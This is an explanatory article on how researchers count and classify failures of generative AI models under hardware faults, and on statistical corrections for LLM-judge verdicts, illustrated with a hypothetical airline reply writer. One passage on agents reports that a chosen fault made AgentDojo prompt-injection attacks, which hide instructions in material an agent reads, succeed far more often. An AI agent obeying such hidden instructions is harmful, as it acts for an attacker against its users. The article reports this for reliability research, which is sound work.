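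The possible outcomes depend on where researchers inject the fault. Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions use, some of which hold memory addresses, and a wrong address often crashes the program. A single fault disrupted 21.7% of runs on average across six small models. Nearly all of these disruptions must have been crashes, because 3,000 single-fault runs on each model produced only 200 silent data corruptions (SDCs) in total, about 1.1% of runs. Sun and colleagues damaged weights, which doesn't corrupt addresses, so they classify the models' direct answers only as masked or SDC.

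The choice of tool can also change the estimate. The University of British Columbia's project page *Resilience Assessment of ML Models under Hardware Faults* compares a tool that corrupts the results of whole operations with one that corrupts individual instructions. The operation-level tool made machine-learning programs look 3.5 times less reliable on average.

Crashes can hide SDCs. When Chai and colleagues injected eight faults per run, they disrupted 85.6% of runs, but the share of SDCs grew much more slowly than the share of crashes. They suggest that many runs crashed before delivering a wrong output. If 600 of 1,000 runs crash and 40 of the other 400 end in an SDC, the SDC rate is 4% of all runs but 10% of completed ones. A reader needs the counts of runs, crashes and SDCs to calculate both rates. The airline would also count a crash as a failure if the customer got no reply, though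 she would not have a false deadline.

### Making the runs repeatable

A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different replies to the same prompt even without a fault. Researchers therefore use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the token with the highest score. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built it into their injection tool, LLMFI, so that the same prompt always produces the same output unless a fault changes it. Image generators start from random noise, so the experiments in *DRIFT* (2026) keep that noise fixed.

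Greedy decoding lets researchers attribute a change to the fault, but the change may still be trivial. A tiny disturbance can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied words, just as it can reverse a classifier's ranking of two nearly tied queues, and the model then continues the sentence from the new word. For example, "You have 30 days to claim" might become "You can claim within 30 days".

The decoding method is also part of the system under test. Sun and colleagues compared greedy decoding with *beam search*, which develops several candidate texts at once and can drop one that a fault has damaged. Beam search withstood computational faults better in two models trained specifically for translation and summarization, but the differences in other models were not statistically significant. Results from greedy decoding may not apply to a deployed model that samples its words.

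### Competing rules for a wrong sentence

In an early study, *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) injected faults into five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and found them "quite resilient" overall. A blog summary with the same title by monkemanx (2026) reports over 210,000 injections and an average SDC rate of 0.9%. Agarwal and colleagues also scored how similar each corrupted output was to the correct one, but a high score can hide an important difference in meaning. They therefore sorted corrupted outputs by hand into malformed text, well-formed text with the wrong meaning, and correct rewordings. Since the corrupted outputs included correct rewordings, the SDC rate apparently counted some harmless changes.

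UBC gives an example in which T5 had to translate "The House rose and observed a minute's silence" into French. The fault-free translation began "L'Assemblée se levera". One fault changed the subject to "Le Parlement", which UBC classes as semantically correct, and another produced an unrelated sentence about somebody having had the chance to speak. The change of noun is harmless compared with the fault-free run. But the fault-free translation already had the wrong tense, since "se levera" means "will rise" and the English is in the past tense, and the "Le Parlement" version has the same error.

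Later studies use at least three rules. Chai and colleagues count any token that differs from the fault-free output as an SDC. For multiple-choice and mathematical questions, Sun and colleagues compare the final answer with the reference answer and ignore the fault-free output. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to protect models from faults, counts an output as an SDC only if it differs from the fault-free output and is wrong in meaning. For example, it treats "The number of people is 5" as a masked fault if the fault-free answer was "There are 5 people".

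Suppose the airline's limit is 30 days, and it applies each rule to four pairs of replies:

| Fault-free reply | Reply with the fault | Any changed token (Chai and colleagues) | Differs from the reference (Sun and colleagues) | Changed and wrong (*FT2*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days" | "You can claim within 30 days" | SDC | Masked | Masked |
| "You have 30 days" | "You have 70 days" | SDC | SDC | SDC |
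| "You have 14 days" | "You have 14 days" | Masked | SDC | Not tested |
| "You have 14 days" | "You have 30 days" | SDC | Masked | Not tested |

The rules give the same classification only for the false promise of 70 days. *FT2* leaves out the last two rows because it uses only requests that the model answers correctly without a fault. Chai and colleagues make the same selection when they compare tasks scored by accuracy. This selection keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the count, but the experiment then can't show a fault correcting one.

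Such corrections occur. Sun and colleagues found that computational faults considerably improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods. They report each score as a fraction of its fault-free value. This removes the mistakes the model makes without faults from the average, but corrections can still offset new mistakes, as they do in a classifier's accuracy.

Faults can change many outputs while lowering average quality only slightly. Sun and colleagues showed this in a *mixture-of-experts* model, where a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks. They injected memory faults into the router during translation. The choice of sub-networks changed in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those the output had at least one changed token. At least 37% of all runs would therefore be SDCs under Chai and colleagues' rule, yet the average BLEU score, which measures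 overlap with a reference translation, fell by only 2.1%. Neither figure gives the share of translations that became wrong. The small drop in BLEU could come from many harmless rewordings or from one translation in fifty becoming unintelligible.

### Distorted and subtly wrong outputs

Sun and colleagues divide wrong outputs into *distorted* ones, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, and *subtly wrong* ones, which read normally but contain false information. In *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, a set of slides about the study, Yang gives examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One problem asks for the weight of a bag that holds 25 chocolate bars and 80 candied apples. Without a fault, the model correctly answered 2,600 grams. One fault made it write "5 bars" instead of 25, and it then calculated 1,800 grams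 with no other error. Another fault made it fill the answer with exclamation marks.

In a second problem, Raymond had a son at 23 and was born six years before Samantha, who is 31. The fault-free model adds 6 to 31 and calculates that the son was born 14 years ago. The faulty run subtracts 6 instead, which makes Raymond 25. Its remaining steps are correct given that age, but they lead to the wrong answer of two years.

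On these problems, memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs and computational faults only 0.89 to 1.21%. Flips in the highest two of a weight's 16 bits caused most of the distortion, and flips in the top exponent bit were the worst. A fault that flips two of 16 bits hits any given bit with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. The measured 13.28% is roughly what one would expect if flipping the top exponent bit nearly always distorts the output and flipping the others seldom does. This share would be different if some bits in real hardware were more likely to flip than others.

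Software can catch many distorted outputs. Zhu, Conde and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED) for Large Language Models*, flipped single bits in a summarising model and a translation model. In the summarising model, a flip in the top exponent bit could produce the same irrelevant text whatever the input, while a flip in the fifth exponent bit caused only grammatical mistakes. Their detector feeds linguistic features of the output to a small classifier, which was over 90% accurate on both models. This method relies on a sound model writing normal text. A reply that wrongly promises 70 days is also normal text, so its linguistic features give the detector little evidence of the error.

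The number of subtly wrong outputs is harder to interpret because any answer that differs from the reference counts as an SDC, even on problems the model always gets wrong. Subtly wrong outputs made up most of the SDCs in every case except Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults. The 13.28% probably refers to Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell by 13.09% of its fault-free value under memory faults. If distortion affected right and wrong answers equally often, it would account for the whole drop. In that case, the faults may have added few subtly wrong answers beyond the model's usual ones, or about as many as they corrected. The candy-bag and birthday examples prove that faults can cause subtle mistakes, but how often they do so can't be determined from the totals.

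### How much of the gap comes from the yardstick

Sun and colleagues found that faults lowered scores by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on generative tasks. They conclude that generative tasks are more vulnerable, but attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the tasks are evaluated.

In the multiple-choice tests, the model generates no text and works like a classifier, so a fault matters only if it changes which option scores highest. A written solution may have hundreds of tokens, and one wrong sign can make it incorrect. This difference would remain under any scoring method. The airline's reply-writing model is also vulnerable to single errors of this kind.

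Guessing also contributes to the gap. Suppose faults completely ruin 3% of runs, and the fault-free model scores 70% on both multiple-choice questions and written solutions. With four options, a ruined run still produces the correct answer about a quarter of the time, so multiple-choice accuracy falls to 68.65%, a relative drop of 1.9%. A ruined calculation is practically never right, so accuracy on written solutions falls to 67.9%, a relative drop of 3%. Much of the measured gap could therefore appear even if faults ruin the same number of runs on both tasks.

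The generative average also mixes different metrics. Sun and colleagues scored mathematics by the final answer, translation by BLEU and a similar measure, summaries by ROUGE, and answers to questions about a text by exact match and F1. A 3% fall in BLEU doesn't mean that 3% of translations became wrong. Still, the overlap scores can't explain the whole gap, because GSM8K, which is scored right or wrong, had the largest average drop of any task, 3.85%.

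Huang and colleagues' experiments, which covered three models and 13 tasks, show a different gap between multiple-choice and generative tasks. Averaged over the models, the largest drop was 4.25 percentage points for multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 for generative tasks. But the models scored 83.71% on that multiple-choice task and only 42.43% on that generative one, so the relative drops are about 5% and 12%. Generative tasks therefore look slightly more fragile than multiple-choice tasks when the drop is reported in percentage points, and more than twice as fragile when it is reported in relative terms.

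Huang and colleagues had models write out their multiple-choice answers instead of ranking the options, so a program had to extract each answer from the text. The first generated token determines the answer, so a fault injected later should not affect accuracy. But for Microsoft's Phi model on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 82.82% to 82.71%. Huang and colleagues attribute such changes to noise in the answer extraction. With greedy decoding, the fault most likely altered some text after the answer and caused the program to extract the wrong answer. In that case, the oracle misclassified an output whose answer was still correct.

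When a model is weak, its accuracy may not reveal the effect of a fault. On XCOPA, a test of everyday reasoning in several languages, the models did little better than chance, and faults barely changed their scores. When a fault replaces one guess with another, it is about as likely to correct an answer as to make it wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore consider resilience results meaningful only when the model is accurate enough without faults.

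They also noticed that DeepSeek's model sometimes switched from English to Chinese. A program that extracts only an option letter could accept such an answer, but a customer who wrote to the airline in English may not be able to read it. The airline's criterion would therefore have to cover the language of the reply.

A fairer comparison would ask the model the same questions in both multiple-choice and free-response form, and count only the answers that were correct without the fault but wrong with it. An analyst could then correct the multiple-choice figure for lucky guesses.

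### A tree that nobody asked for

Generated videos have no reference answer. Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026), in *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, note this "absence of discrete correctness criteria" and use two kinds of judgement instead. They injected more than 300,000 faults into three models that generate two-second videos from written prompts, and scored the results with VBench, which combines 16 measures of visual quality and fit to the prompt. The total score fell by only 0.3 to 3.7%.

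Coalson and colleagues also sorted 300 of the faulty videos by hand. A *minor* change was small or imperceptible, a *major* change was at least one substantial difference from the original, and a *distorted* video was severely corrupted, for example pure static. Memory faults caused major changes or distortion in 28% of videos, and computational faults did so in 7%. The researchers conclude that standard scores understate the visible failures.

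One of their major changes came from a prompt for a dilapidated phone booth on a sidewalk, "frozen in time". The fault added a tree and altered the paving. The prompt doesn't mention a tree, and many sidewalks have them. If the booth still looks dilapidated and stands on a sidewalk, the tree is not a failure by the prompt alone, and a customer who saw only that version would have no reason to complain.

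If a video has to follow an earlier shot of the same street, a tree that wasn't in that shot is a continuity mistake. The analyst then has to judge the video together with the earlier shot.

The 28% therefore measures how often a fault visibly changed a video, with 17% major changes and 11% distortions. If every distorted video is a failure, every minor change is harmless, and the originals were all acceptable, then between 11% and 28% of memory faults caused a failure, depending on how many of the videos with major changes no longer matched their prompts. For computational faults, the range is 5% to 7%. With only 150 videos for each kind of fault, these shares could be off by several percentage points.

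This weakens the argument that VBench missed the major changes, because a score for how well a video fits its prompt should stay the same when a harmless tree appears. The argument is stronger for distorted videos. If videos of static scored zero, an 11% share of them would lower the average by about 11%, but no model's total fell by more than 3.7%. Ruined videos evidently still receive a substantial score on VBench.

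For still images, *DRIFT* more clearly separates whether a fault changed the output from whether the output is still good. Its main measure, LPIPS, measures how much the faulty image differs from the fault-free one. It also reports CLIP, which estimates how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward, which predicts how much people would like it. If a fault added a tree to the image, LPIPS would change, but the other two scores would not necessarily fall.

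### Which wrong answers the fault caused

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, looked at the form that wrong outputs take. They flipped bits at random throughout a model's weights and sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

- *Token corruption*: meaningless or malformed text.
- *Language drift*: grammatical text that mixes languages.
- *Logical corruption*: coherent text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
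- *Premature termination*: an answer that stops before the reasoning is complete.

The models solved competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024 and wrote programs for LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues varied the *bit error rate*, the probability that a given bit flips, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. Logical corruption dominated at the lowest rates and token corruption at the highest. They interpret this as a staged decline, with the reasoning failing after a few bit flips and the language itself failing after many.

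The lowest rate does not support that reading. One of the models has 1.5 billion parameters. If each occupies 16 bits, the expected number of flipped bits is

1.5 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁻¹² = 0.024.

About 98% of runs would have no flipped bit. Wen and colleagues repeated each setting ten times. If they drew new flips each time, there is a 79% chance that all ten runs used an undamaged model. Even for their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the expected number of flips would be only 0.13 per run.

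The wrong answers at that rate are therefore almost certainly ordinary mistakes. AIME problems are hard, and a small model fails many of them on sound hardware, usually in coherent text with a faulty derivation. Such answers also meet the definition of logical corruption. The obvious remedy is to exclude problems that the fault-free model gets wrong, but Wen and colleagues do not describe doing this. They list rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ as typical for error-corrected memory in data centres, so the experiment is least informative about faults in the setting closest to ordinary use.

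The results at high rates are much more convincing. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, an average of 240 bits would flip in the same small model, about 15 of them the top bit of an exponent. Fault-free models rarely produce gibberish, so it is safe to attribute most of the token corruption to the faults. The four types would also be useful for describing outputs that became wrong only after fault injection, once someone has identified them.

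### When an agent can try again

An *agent* is a language model that takes actions through other software, reads the results and decides what to do next. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits of one weight and left them flipped for the whole task. They compared over 4,300 such runs with more than 2,400 runs without faults.

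Agents sometimes recovered from a wrong intermediate output. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents use tools such as messaging software, agents completed the task after 3.3 to 25.9% of malformed tool requests, depending on the model. An agent might detect that the tool had not produced the intended result, or check its request against the required format, and then send a corrected request. In the 2004 taxonomy, the malformed request is an error inside the agent, and no failure occurs if the user gets the requested result. Agents never recovered from a *token storm*, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit.

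Some malformed requests probably had nothing to do with the fault. Rubey and colleagues give a rate of 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, 11.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.3% for Granite 4.1. Two flipped bits in one weight are unlikely to do that much more harm in one model than in the others, so Qwen3.8-27B may often format its requests badly even without a fault. Its rate in clean runs would show whether it does.

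Task outcome, execution cost, and security or alignment effects are recorded separately because a run can be fine in one respect and bad in another. On HomeBench, a smart-home test, faults reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and lengthened the average output by 51.3%. Across all the tests, output grew by 38.0%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase. An airline waiting for such a run, for example, could send a correct reply too late.

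The faults could also affect security without making the agent worse at its tasks. AgentDojo includes attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. On average, the faults hardly changed how often these attacks succeeded. But Rubey and colleagues also tested one fault on every task, choosing it because it had already led to a successful attack. This fault, which is not typical, raised the attack success rate from 31% to 43% overall and from 57% to 92% in the Slack tasks. The agent completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% without the fault, so the fault would have been classified as harmless if judged by task completion alone.

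Rubey and colleagues also saw subtler mistakes, in which the agent wrote fluently and sent a valid request with wrong content, such as an incorrect number. To find these, someone has to check what the agent did against what the user wanted.

### Recording change and acceptability separately

The studies disagree about outcomes mainly because they use one label for both whether the fault changed the output and whether the output is acceptable. An analyst can avoid this by recording the two separately, along with whether the fault-free output is acceptable.

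Suppose the airline injects one fault into each of 1,000 runs of its reply writer. Thirty runs crash or hang, and it sorts the other 970 like this:

| Change from the fault-free reply | Acceptable with the fault | Unacceptable with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 780 masked faults | 40 ordinary wrong replies |
| Wording only | 60 masked faults | 5 ordinary wrong replies, reworded |
| Meaning | 40 masked faults with a harmless change, and 5 corrections | 30 SDCs, and 10 wrong replies that replaced other wrong replies |

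A change counts as a change of meaning if it alters anything the failure criterion covers, including the language of the reply. The tree in the video would be a harmless change of meaning unless it broke continuity with an earlier shot.

The published rules would give very different SDC rates for these runs. Counting every changed reply gives 150, or 15%. Counting every wrong reply, whether or not the fault caused the error, gives 85, or 8.5%. Counting only the replies that a fault turned from acceptable to unacceptable gives 30, or 3%. If analysts publish the whole table, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

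The airline has to judge only the 150 changed replies and the fault-free reply to each request, because an unchanged reply has the same verdict as the fault-free one. The judges should see the replies in random order, without knowing which came from a faulty run, or they may look harder for mistakes in those. They should also be able to mark a reply as undecided or reading-dependent. For example, if a fault changes "Yes" to "No" in answer to the ambiguous question about changing a flight on Friday, the meaning has changed, but the judges can't tell whether the reply became wrong until they know which day the customer flies.

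Each of the 30 SDCs then needs a severity grade and a label of distorted or subtly wrong. A customer who receives a distorted answer, such as a row of exclamation marks, will ask again, which is a severity 2 failure under the airline's criterion. A subtly wrong answer, such as "You have 70 days", may cause her to lose her refund.

If the model samples its words, or works as an agent whose runs vary, there is no single fault-free output to compare with. The airline would have to run each request several times with and without the fault, and compare how often the results are unacceptable. It could count a reply from a run with the fault as changed if no fault-free run gives a reply with the same meaning, but ten fault-free runs have a 35% chance of missing a reply that the fault-free model gives one time in ten.

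## Turning verdicts into failure rates

The simplest failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of outputs. It is accurate only if the oracle gave a verdict on every output and made no mistakes, which is unusual for generated text. The airline's figures in this section are hypothetical.

### Outputs without a verdict

Suppose the airline tests 1,000 replies. Its judges find 870 correct and 90 wrong, and leave 40 undecided. If all 40 are correct, the failure rate is 90/1,000, or 9.0%. If all 40 are wrong, it is 130/1,000, or 13.0%. The true rate for these replies lies between the two. Dropping the undecided replies gives 90/960, or 9.4%.

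The 9.0% is defensible as a minimum, because there are 90 failures even if every undecided reply is correct. A manager can use it to show that the model isn't ready. Using 9.4% means assuming that undecided replies fail as often as the others, which would make about four of the 40 wrong. That is reasonable if the verdicts are missing for reasons unrelated to the replies, such as a rater falling ill halfway through a batch, but it is hard to defend if the judges left the difficult cases undecided, as the physicians in the German study tended to do.

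A safety claim should use the upper figure of 13.0%, which counts the 40 undecided replies as failures. Such a claim puts a limit on how common failures are, and only the upper figure supports that limit however the undecided replies are eventually judged. The upper figure is also harder to manipulate. If a tester relabelled 30 of the 90 failures as undecided, the minimum would fall to 6.0% and the rate excluding undecided replies to 6.5%, but the upper figure would stay at 13.0%.

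The upper figure may be far too pessimistic, so a better-informed judge is worth finding for the undecided replies. If the refunds manager settles 30 of the 40 and finds 12 of those 30 wrong, the range narrows to between 10.2% and 11.2%. The analyst treats reading-dependent replies the same way as undecided ones, counting them as correct for the lower figure and as failures for the upper one.

Verdicts from model judges can also be missing, because software can't always read them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, records an unreadable verdict as missing and skips that judge for that item. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gave readable verdicts on only 54% of the items in one benchmark. Other judges on a panel can cover the remaining items, but if Llama 3.1 8B were the only oracle, the upper and lower figures for the failure rate would be 46 points apart.

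Neither figure allows for sampling error. Another 1,000 replies would give somewhat different counts, and adding a 95% margin on each side widens the airline's range to about 7% to 15%. Testing more replies shrinks those margins, but the four-point gap between the figures remains as long as the judges can't decide 4% of cases.

### Correcting for the oracle's mistakes

Now suppose a model judge assesses 10,000 replies and flags 12% of them as failures. By comparing its verdicts with people's, the airline has found that it catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of correct replies, so it wrongly flags the other 5%. Let π be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches (its *sensitivity*) and f its false-alarm rate. The share of replies it flags is

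p = sπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f)/(s − f) = (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07/0.75 ≈ 9.3%.

Every 1,000 replies then contain about 93 failures, and the judge flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 correct replies, for a total of 120 flags.

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They write it with the *specificity*, 1 − f, and estimate accuracy instead of failures, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Error rates from one paper can be used directly in another's formula only if both papers treat the same outcome as positive.

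The uncorrected 12% is too high because there are so many correct replies that even a low false-alarm rate produces many flags. With this judge, misses and false alarms cancel when the true failure rate is 20%. The uncorrected figure is too high below that rate and too low above it. If only 1% of the replies were wrong, the judge would still flag almost 6%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

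The airline doesn't know s and f exactly. Suppose it estimated them from a random sample of 400 replies labelled by people, in which the judge flagged 32 of the 40 failures and 18 of the 360 correct replies. (If the airline had added extra flagged replies to the sample, it would first have to weight them back to their real share.) Lee and colleagues' variance formula, rewritten for failures, is

Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²,

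where n is the number of replies that only the judge assessed, m₁ the number of labelled failures and m₀ the number of labelled correct replies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.1% to 12.6%. About 70% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate and only 7% from the number of replies judged, so running the judge on a million replies would hardly narrow the interval.

The 400 human labels alone give a failure rate of 10.0%, with an interval from 7.1% to 12.9%. That is slightly narrower than the corrected interval, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts have not improved the estimate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses, and none gave a more precise corrected estimate than people's labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies has to be right about 93% of the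 time to improve the estimate when the failure rate is 9.3%, and about 99% of the time when it is 1%.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Other methods make better use of the same data. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), introduced in 2023, takes the judge's failure rate on the large set (12.0%) and subtracts the amount by which the judge's rate exceeded the human rate in the labelled sample. The judge flagged 50 of the 400 labelled replies (12.5%) and people found 40 failures (10.0%), so the estimate is 12.0 − 2.5 = 9.5%.

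A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two figures:

π = 10.0% + λ(12.0% − 12.5%).

The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is 0 and the human figure is unchanged. For the airline, λ is about 0.59 and the estimate is 9.7%.

| Method | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 12.0% | 11.4–12.6% |
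| 400 human labels alone | 10.0% | 7.1–12.9% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.3% | 6.1–12.6% |
| PPI | 9.5% | 6.9–12.1% |
| PPI++ | 9.7% | 7.5–11.9% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest but the least trustworthy, because it covers sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for pass-or-fail verdicts PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, treating 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per pair) as the human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be much use for a figure between 0 and 100. In some of the comparisons, the uncorrected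 interval never contained the true figure. These judges were much weaker than the airline's, so the methods would normally differ less.

Some newer variants are designed to limit the harm a poor judge can do. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict when the judge will agree with people, and uses the judge's verdicts mainly in those cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) fits the failure rate by maximum likelihood, with limits on how bad the judge can be. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods in this family assume nobody chooses which outputs to label based on earlier verdicts. An airline breaks that assumption if its raters look for more replies like the last bad one.

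Sometimes the airline only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that the system is not good enough and certifies it only if the data contradict that. The method calculates the share of replies that the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers this share to allow for uncertainty in s, f and the sample. For a limit of 15%, the airline's judge would flag 16.25% of replies, which the allowance lowers to a threshold of 13.9%. The judge actually flagged 12%, so the system passes. For a limit of 12%, the threshold is 11.8% and the system narrowly fails, although the best estimates of its failure rate are all 10% or less. Feng and colleagues found that tests based on PPI usually certified more of the systems that deserved it, but they argue for their own method because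 it shows how good the judge has to be.

### When the corrections break down

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by s − f, which is 0 for a judge that flags good and bad replies equally often. When s − f is close to 0, small errors in the estimates of s and f cause large errors in the corrected failure rate. The formula can also return impossible values. If the airline's judge had flagged only 4% of replies, the corrected failure rate would be −1.3%.

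Corrected rates sometimes fall below zero or above 100%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative, because the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero, which is common. An analyst who does this should report it, because a result well below zero suggests that the estimated error rates don't fit the data.

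A judge that flags nothing is even worse, because the formula can then only return zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. An airline that gets a failure rate near zero from its judge should first check how many known failures the judge catches.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled replies and the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so a correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind under one judge and 22 points behind under the other. Both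 confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at between 13 and 15 points. When judges are this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI needs the labelled replies to have the same failure rate as the replies being reported on. Suppose the airline's human labels came from an earlier month when 20% of replies were wrong. At that rate the judge's misses and false alarms cancel, so PPI would leave this month's 12.0% uncorrected, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 9.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, but their argument holds only if the judge's error rates stay constant while the failure rate changes. Fiedler's results are a reason not to assume this after a change of model. The airline can avoid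 the problem by labelling a fresh random sample of the replies it is reporting on, in which case PPI++ is the better choice.

### When no test fails

Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. In the extreme case a test finds no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If each of n independent tests fails with probability π, the chance that none fails is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

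(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of 3,000 replies fails, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A single failure raises the bound to about 0.16%. A single undecided reply has the same effect if the airline counts it as a failure, which a safety claim requires.

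The calculation assumes that the oracle catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the chance that a test reveals a failure is 0.8π, and the bound becomes 3/(3,000 × 0.8) = 0.125%. The airline would need 3,750 clean tests to restore the 0.1% bound. The 80% is also uncertain. If it comes from catching 32 of 40 failures, it is compatible with a true rate as low as 64%, which would put the bound at about 0.16%. The oracle may also catch rare failures less often than the common ones used to estimate its catch rate.

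Independence between tests matters just as much. If the 3,000 messages are 300 originals with ten light rewordings each, and the model nearly always treats rewordings of the same original alike, they provide little more evidence than 300 independent tests, and the bound is close to 1%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. The statistical guarantees that Dobriban reviews assume that the calibration prompts represent future users' prompts, and the rule of three assumes the same of the test prompts. Suppose 2% of real customers ask about tickets bought with points, the model answers all of them wrongly, and the test set contains no such questions. The model could pass all 3,000 tests, and the airline could report a bound of 0.1% while at least 2% of its customers receive wrong replies. The airline can't detect this from the test results, so it has to compare the test messages with its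 actual traffic, and test again when the model, the policy or the mix of customers changes.

### Replies that vary between runs

When replies to the same request vary, the analyst has to choose between counting failed runs and counting failed requests. Suppose the airline sends each of 100 requests ten times and finds 50 wrong replies among the 1,000. They could be spread very differently:

| Measure | Five requests fail every time | Fifty requests fail once each |
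|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 5% | 5% |
| Requests that fail at least once | 5% | 50% |
| Requests that fail in most runs | 5% | 0% |

The failure rate per run is usually what matters to customers, because each customer gets one reply. The rates per request help the airline find the cause of the failures. Five requests that always fail suggest a gap in the policy text or the instructions, while fifty that fail occasionally suggest the model is unreliable across a wide range of requests.

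Dobslaw and colleagues call an oracle *atomic* if it judges a single run, and *aggregated* if it combines the results of several runs into one verdict, for example by failing a request on any bad run or by accepting a majority of good ones. Reports of an aggregated verdict should state the number of runs, because a request that fails 1% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A majority rule can hide frequent failures, since a request that gives a false deadline in four runs out of ten would pass.

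In the 2026 version of their taxonomy, Dobslaw and colleagues point out that repeated verdicts can come from rerunning the system or from rerunning the judge on the same output. The appropriate way to combine the verdicts depends on which was rerun. Taking the majority of five verdicts on one reply removes some of the judge's random mistakes, but doing the same across five replies removes real failures from the count, even though customers will still receive them. None of the six open-source testing tools they examined had an explicit way to combine repeated runs of one input.

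Repeated runs are also weaker evidence than new requests. If the same five requests fail every time, the airline has observed five failures in 100 requests, and the 95% interval for its failure rate is about 2% to 11%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would narrow this to about 4% to 7%. One solution is to resample whole requests, with all their runs, when calculating the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples whole scientific papers, with all the comments on them.

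### Failures per billion hours

Hardware engineers measure failure rates over time, in *failures in time* (FIT), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Li and colleagues calculate the rate for a chip by adding up its components:

FIT = Σ R_raw × S_component × SDC_component.

R_raw is the rate of raw faults per megabit, S_component is the size of the component in megabits, and SDC_component is the probability that a fault there causes a silent data corruption. They estimated R_raw at 20.49 FIT per megabit by extrapolating from published measurements of an older generation of chips, after correcting a mistake they found in those measurements. Any remaining error in R_raw changes every result by the same proportion.

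A component that holds 10 megabits would suffer 204.9 raw faults per billion hours. If 5% of them count as SDCs, its SDC rate is 10.2 FIT. If only 1% count under a more lenient rule for judging outputs, the rate is 2.0 FIT. Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. The component therefore exceeds the limit under the first rule but not the second, although the memory and the faults are identical. Even 2.0 FIT may be too much, because the limit applies to the whole chip and the part that runs the network is usually a small fraction of it.

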